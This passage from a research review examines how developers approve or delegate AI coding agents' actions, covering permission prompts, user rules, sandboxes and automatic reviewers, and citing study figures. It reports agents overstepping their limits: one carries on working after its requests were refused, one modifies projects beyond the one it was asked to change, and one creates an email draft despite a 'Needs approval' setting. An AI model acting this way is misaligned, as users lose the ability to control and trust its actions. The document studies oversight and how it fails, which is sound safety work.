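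Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision (a few reports involved both problems). In one case of too little information, the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but executes whatever code is in the file. In another example, a user asked the agent Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense script of several chained commands. It also included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future.

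These counts show how approval can fail, but not how often, because people post about accidents and not about the many sessions in which nothing happened. The 80 reports involving automatic approval make up 28% of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the reports cover 13 products and mostly an earlier period, but they don't show that automatic approval causes more than its share of accidents. The 31 reports of uninformative prompts are easier to interpret, because reading such a prompt more carefully would not have revealed what the command was going to do.

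### How developers explain their approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then used the answers to design a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could select more than one answer.

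A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring", which resembles habituation. Other interviewees gave reasons more related to work. One said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another said that with three hours left to deliver software, they would not read anything, but would test the result and ship it if it worked.

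Most people said they were selective, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges and 63.6% doing so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if dangerous requests look dangerous. A familiar-looking command such as `npm run analyze` would not trigger the extra scrutiny, even if it were harmful.

Nearly half of the survey respondents said they read carefully, but in the experiment fewer than one tester in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. These results are not directly comparable, because the two groups were different and people can read a command without recognising the danger. Still, Salerno and colleagues relied on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and they suspected they had underestimated the share who had become less careful. They also recruited through professional contacts and social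 media, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers review more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This need not mean that awareness makes people careless, since approving familiar, low-risk actions quickly can be reasonable, and developers who know the risks may rely more on watching the agent.

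Even refusing an agent's requests may not enforce the limits a developer intends. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. After a while, the agent stopped asking and carried on working. It may have found an acceptable alternative, as agents often do after a refusal, but the developer could not tell whether the new approach respected the intended limits.

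## Changes to the approval process and their results

Even careful readers learn too little from some prompts, such as the `python3 setup.py` request in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. One remedy is to change what prompts show.

### Showing the reviewer more

A complete description of an action can still hide a danger that comes from earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

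Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind and decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. The first, a conventional prompt, briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but summarised the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The volunteer had to judge whether that was allowed.

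| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewing was the volunteers' only task, yet with the conventional prompt they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Much of the problem was a lack of information, as the full log raised the catch rate from 45.0% to 67.5%, and the summary raised it to 75.8%. The summary's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, people using the summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people using the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The summary also made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several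 steps, with volunteers approving 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt.

The extra time matters most to people who are busy with something else. At these speeds, a developer who gets forty prompts in an afternoon would spend about 11 minutes on conventional prompts and 22 minutes on summaries. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, as in the earlier break-even example, the additional 16.9 seconds per prompt save time overall only when a dangerous action would cause more than about 30 hours of work. That is a reason to reserve the longer prompts for actions that could do serious damage. Salerno and colleagues similarly propose that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings for those that are hard to reverse. In their survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, but 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their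 reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

The catch rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave volunteers reason to be suspicious, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. The volunteers also saw only accurate summaries, but the monitoring software that would produce them missed 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. A summary that leaves out a violation could reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have looked more closely, and the experiment did not test whether people notice such mistakes.

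### Letting users set rules in advance

Standing rules, by contrast, are meant to spare the user from making decisions in the middle of a task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether they also protect people better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel arrangements. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages.

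One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with the automatic reviewer and 39.6% for those with their own rules. The adjusted gap between people who decided on every action and those with their own rules was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between people with the automatic reviewer and those with their own rules was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

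Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. When it then requested approval for actions that overreached, they approved 66.8% of the requests, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action.

Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, because participants who chose "never" got no prompts for that category, so the 66.8% leaves out some of the most cautious decisions. But even when the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically are included, 60.4% of all overreach went ahead in the rules group, so the missing decisions don't explain the gap.

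Another possible weakness is that Yan stopped assigning participants at random partway through and placed all new recruits in the rules group, because it was smaller than the others. The gap was 25.0 points among participants who joined before this change, so the later recruits did not create it. But only 16 of those earlier participants were in the rules group, so the estimate is rough.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, and the automatic reviewer cut it to 10, but neither group of participants blocked more overreach than those who saw every prompt. This suggests that removing harmless prompts may not be enough to make people more careful. It is only a weak test of the compliance budget, though, because participants spent little more than two minutes on their decisions and had little time to grow tired. The rules also did not reliably save time in such a short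 session once Yan counted the time taken to set them.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. It is harder to explain why 17 of 23 approved reading private messages. Only 10 of 35 chose "never" for private information, which would have blocked that action without stopping any necessary work, but participants could not have known this when they set their rules.

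Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's decisions, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. Software could also automate more of the process by predicting the decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used answers from 205 participants to build a model that predicted whether people would let an agent use particular personal data. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time on its more confident predictions. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%.

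Those figures measure agreement with what people chose, which may not be what was good for them. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a lasting preference. A model that learns from a tired developer's clicks could learn to approve everything. Some users would also reject automated approval, since 22.4% of respondents in that survey refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

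### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can do. Unlike an "ask" rule, it settles many decisions before the agent starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code that lets the agent change files in the current project folder and connect to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits, and the user gets a prompt only when the agent tries to exceed them.

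Anthropic later reported that the sandbox had reduced permission prompts by 84%, which would turn forty prompts into six or seven. That figure doesn't measure accidents, but the sandbox also protects people who can't interpret the commands. Anthropic made this argument about Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, saying that a non-technical user shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands. It ran the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has shared.

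A sandbox doesn't prevent changes the user didn't want inside the permitted area. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. Tighter limits would have prevented this, but they take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that users have to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing wider access to the network or the computer break the isolation.

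### Replacing the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode uses an automatic reviewer for actions that need judgement. According to Anthropic, the software first allows actions that only read or search files and actions covered by the user's narrow standing rules. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which developers can check in their version history. It ignores broad rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

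Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the automatic reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it. A quick first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower second check reconsiders them. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

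In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the testers refused just 6 commands that the reviewer allowed. Adding a person to the automatic reviewer would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, to 89.6%.

The overlap also suggests that the testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. The reviewer missed 116. If the testers had been as likely to catch those as any others, they would have caught about 16 of them, but they caught 6. These testers were approving nearly everything, though. Someone who carefully checked only a few requests might add much more to what the reviewer catches.

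The reviewer did somewhat worse on actions that agents had taken in real work. In March 2026, Anthropic tested it on 52 cases of overreach from its employees' sessions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. An employee had refused the action in each case or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test could not include overreach that nobody had noticed.

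Used alone, the reviewer's first check missed 6.6% of the overreach but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let more overreach through. Anthropic therefore had to weigh uninterrupted work against protection, as a developer does at each prompt.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks would be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 20,000 actions and ten are dangerous. At the March error rates, the reviewer would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 80 safe ones. A person who received that many false alarms would have good reason to stop reading them. In auto mode, the agent usually responds to a false alarm by trying again, without interrupting the developer.

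Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so the manual sessions could have involved riskier work.

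Handing over decisions can also make it harder for users to know who is deciding. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. In one test, they set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for an action, but it created an email draft without asking. The only ways they found to stop this were to withdraw access to the tool or block the action. Claude Code's auto mode is more open in this respect, because users can switch it on and off.

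### Who knows what the user wants

Wang and colleagues object that an automatic reviewer can't replace the user, because only the user knows their own intent. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves many decisions open. They argue that better models won't solve this, since no model can recover a preference the user never expressed. A direct rule, such as permission to read files in one folder, avoids the guesswork.

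Their survey of 21 production systems from April 2026 supports the argument. Sixteen let users limit an agent's access, 15 asked for approval during the task and 14 let users write rules. They found none that used "intent anchoring", which means checking each action against the user's original request. In their view, companies had independently learned that human participation was more reliable.

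The survey describes what companies had built but not how well it worked. Wang and colleagues call current human participation "broken" because it demands either too much effort or too much trust in the agent. The count of zero is also hard to reconcile with auto mode, which Anthropic had described the month before and which compares actions with the user's messages. Industry practice then moved further from manual approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several Claude Code plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, which many people use for work other than programming.

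The reviewer's errors do support Wang and colleagues' point about intent. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The user could immediately say whether they had.

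But knowing the right answer to an approval prompt protects users only if they think about the prompt. Yan's participants knew which tasks they had assigned, yet those who decided on every action still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond those tasks. The need for the user's knowledge therefore doesn't justify asking about every command.

Wang and colleagues suggest that software look for ambiguities in a request and ask about them earlier, during planning, while the user is still thinking about what the agent should do. An agent told to clean up old branches could ask whether to include the copies on the shared server. This question concerns the user's primary task, and users already reject plans far more often than single commands. Wang and colleagues cite research in which clarifying questions improved coding agents' task success by up to 74%, though that figure measures completed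 tasks, not prevented harm.

Some decisions will still come up during the work. The break-even calculation supports Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves, because a large possible loss justifies even a slow review. None of these experiments measured how many dangerous actions people catch when they review only those rare, high-stakes requests in their own work.
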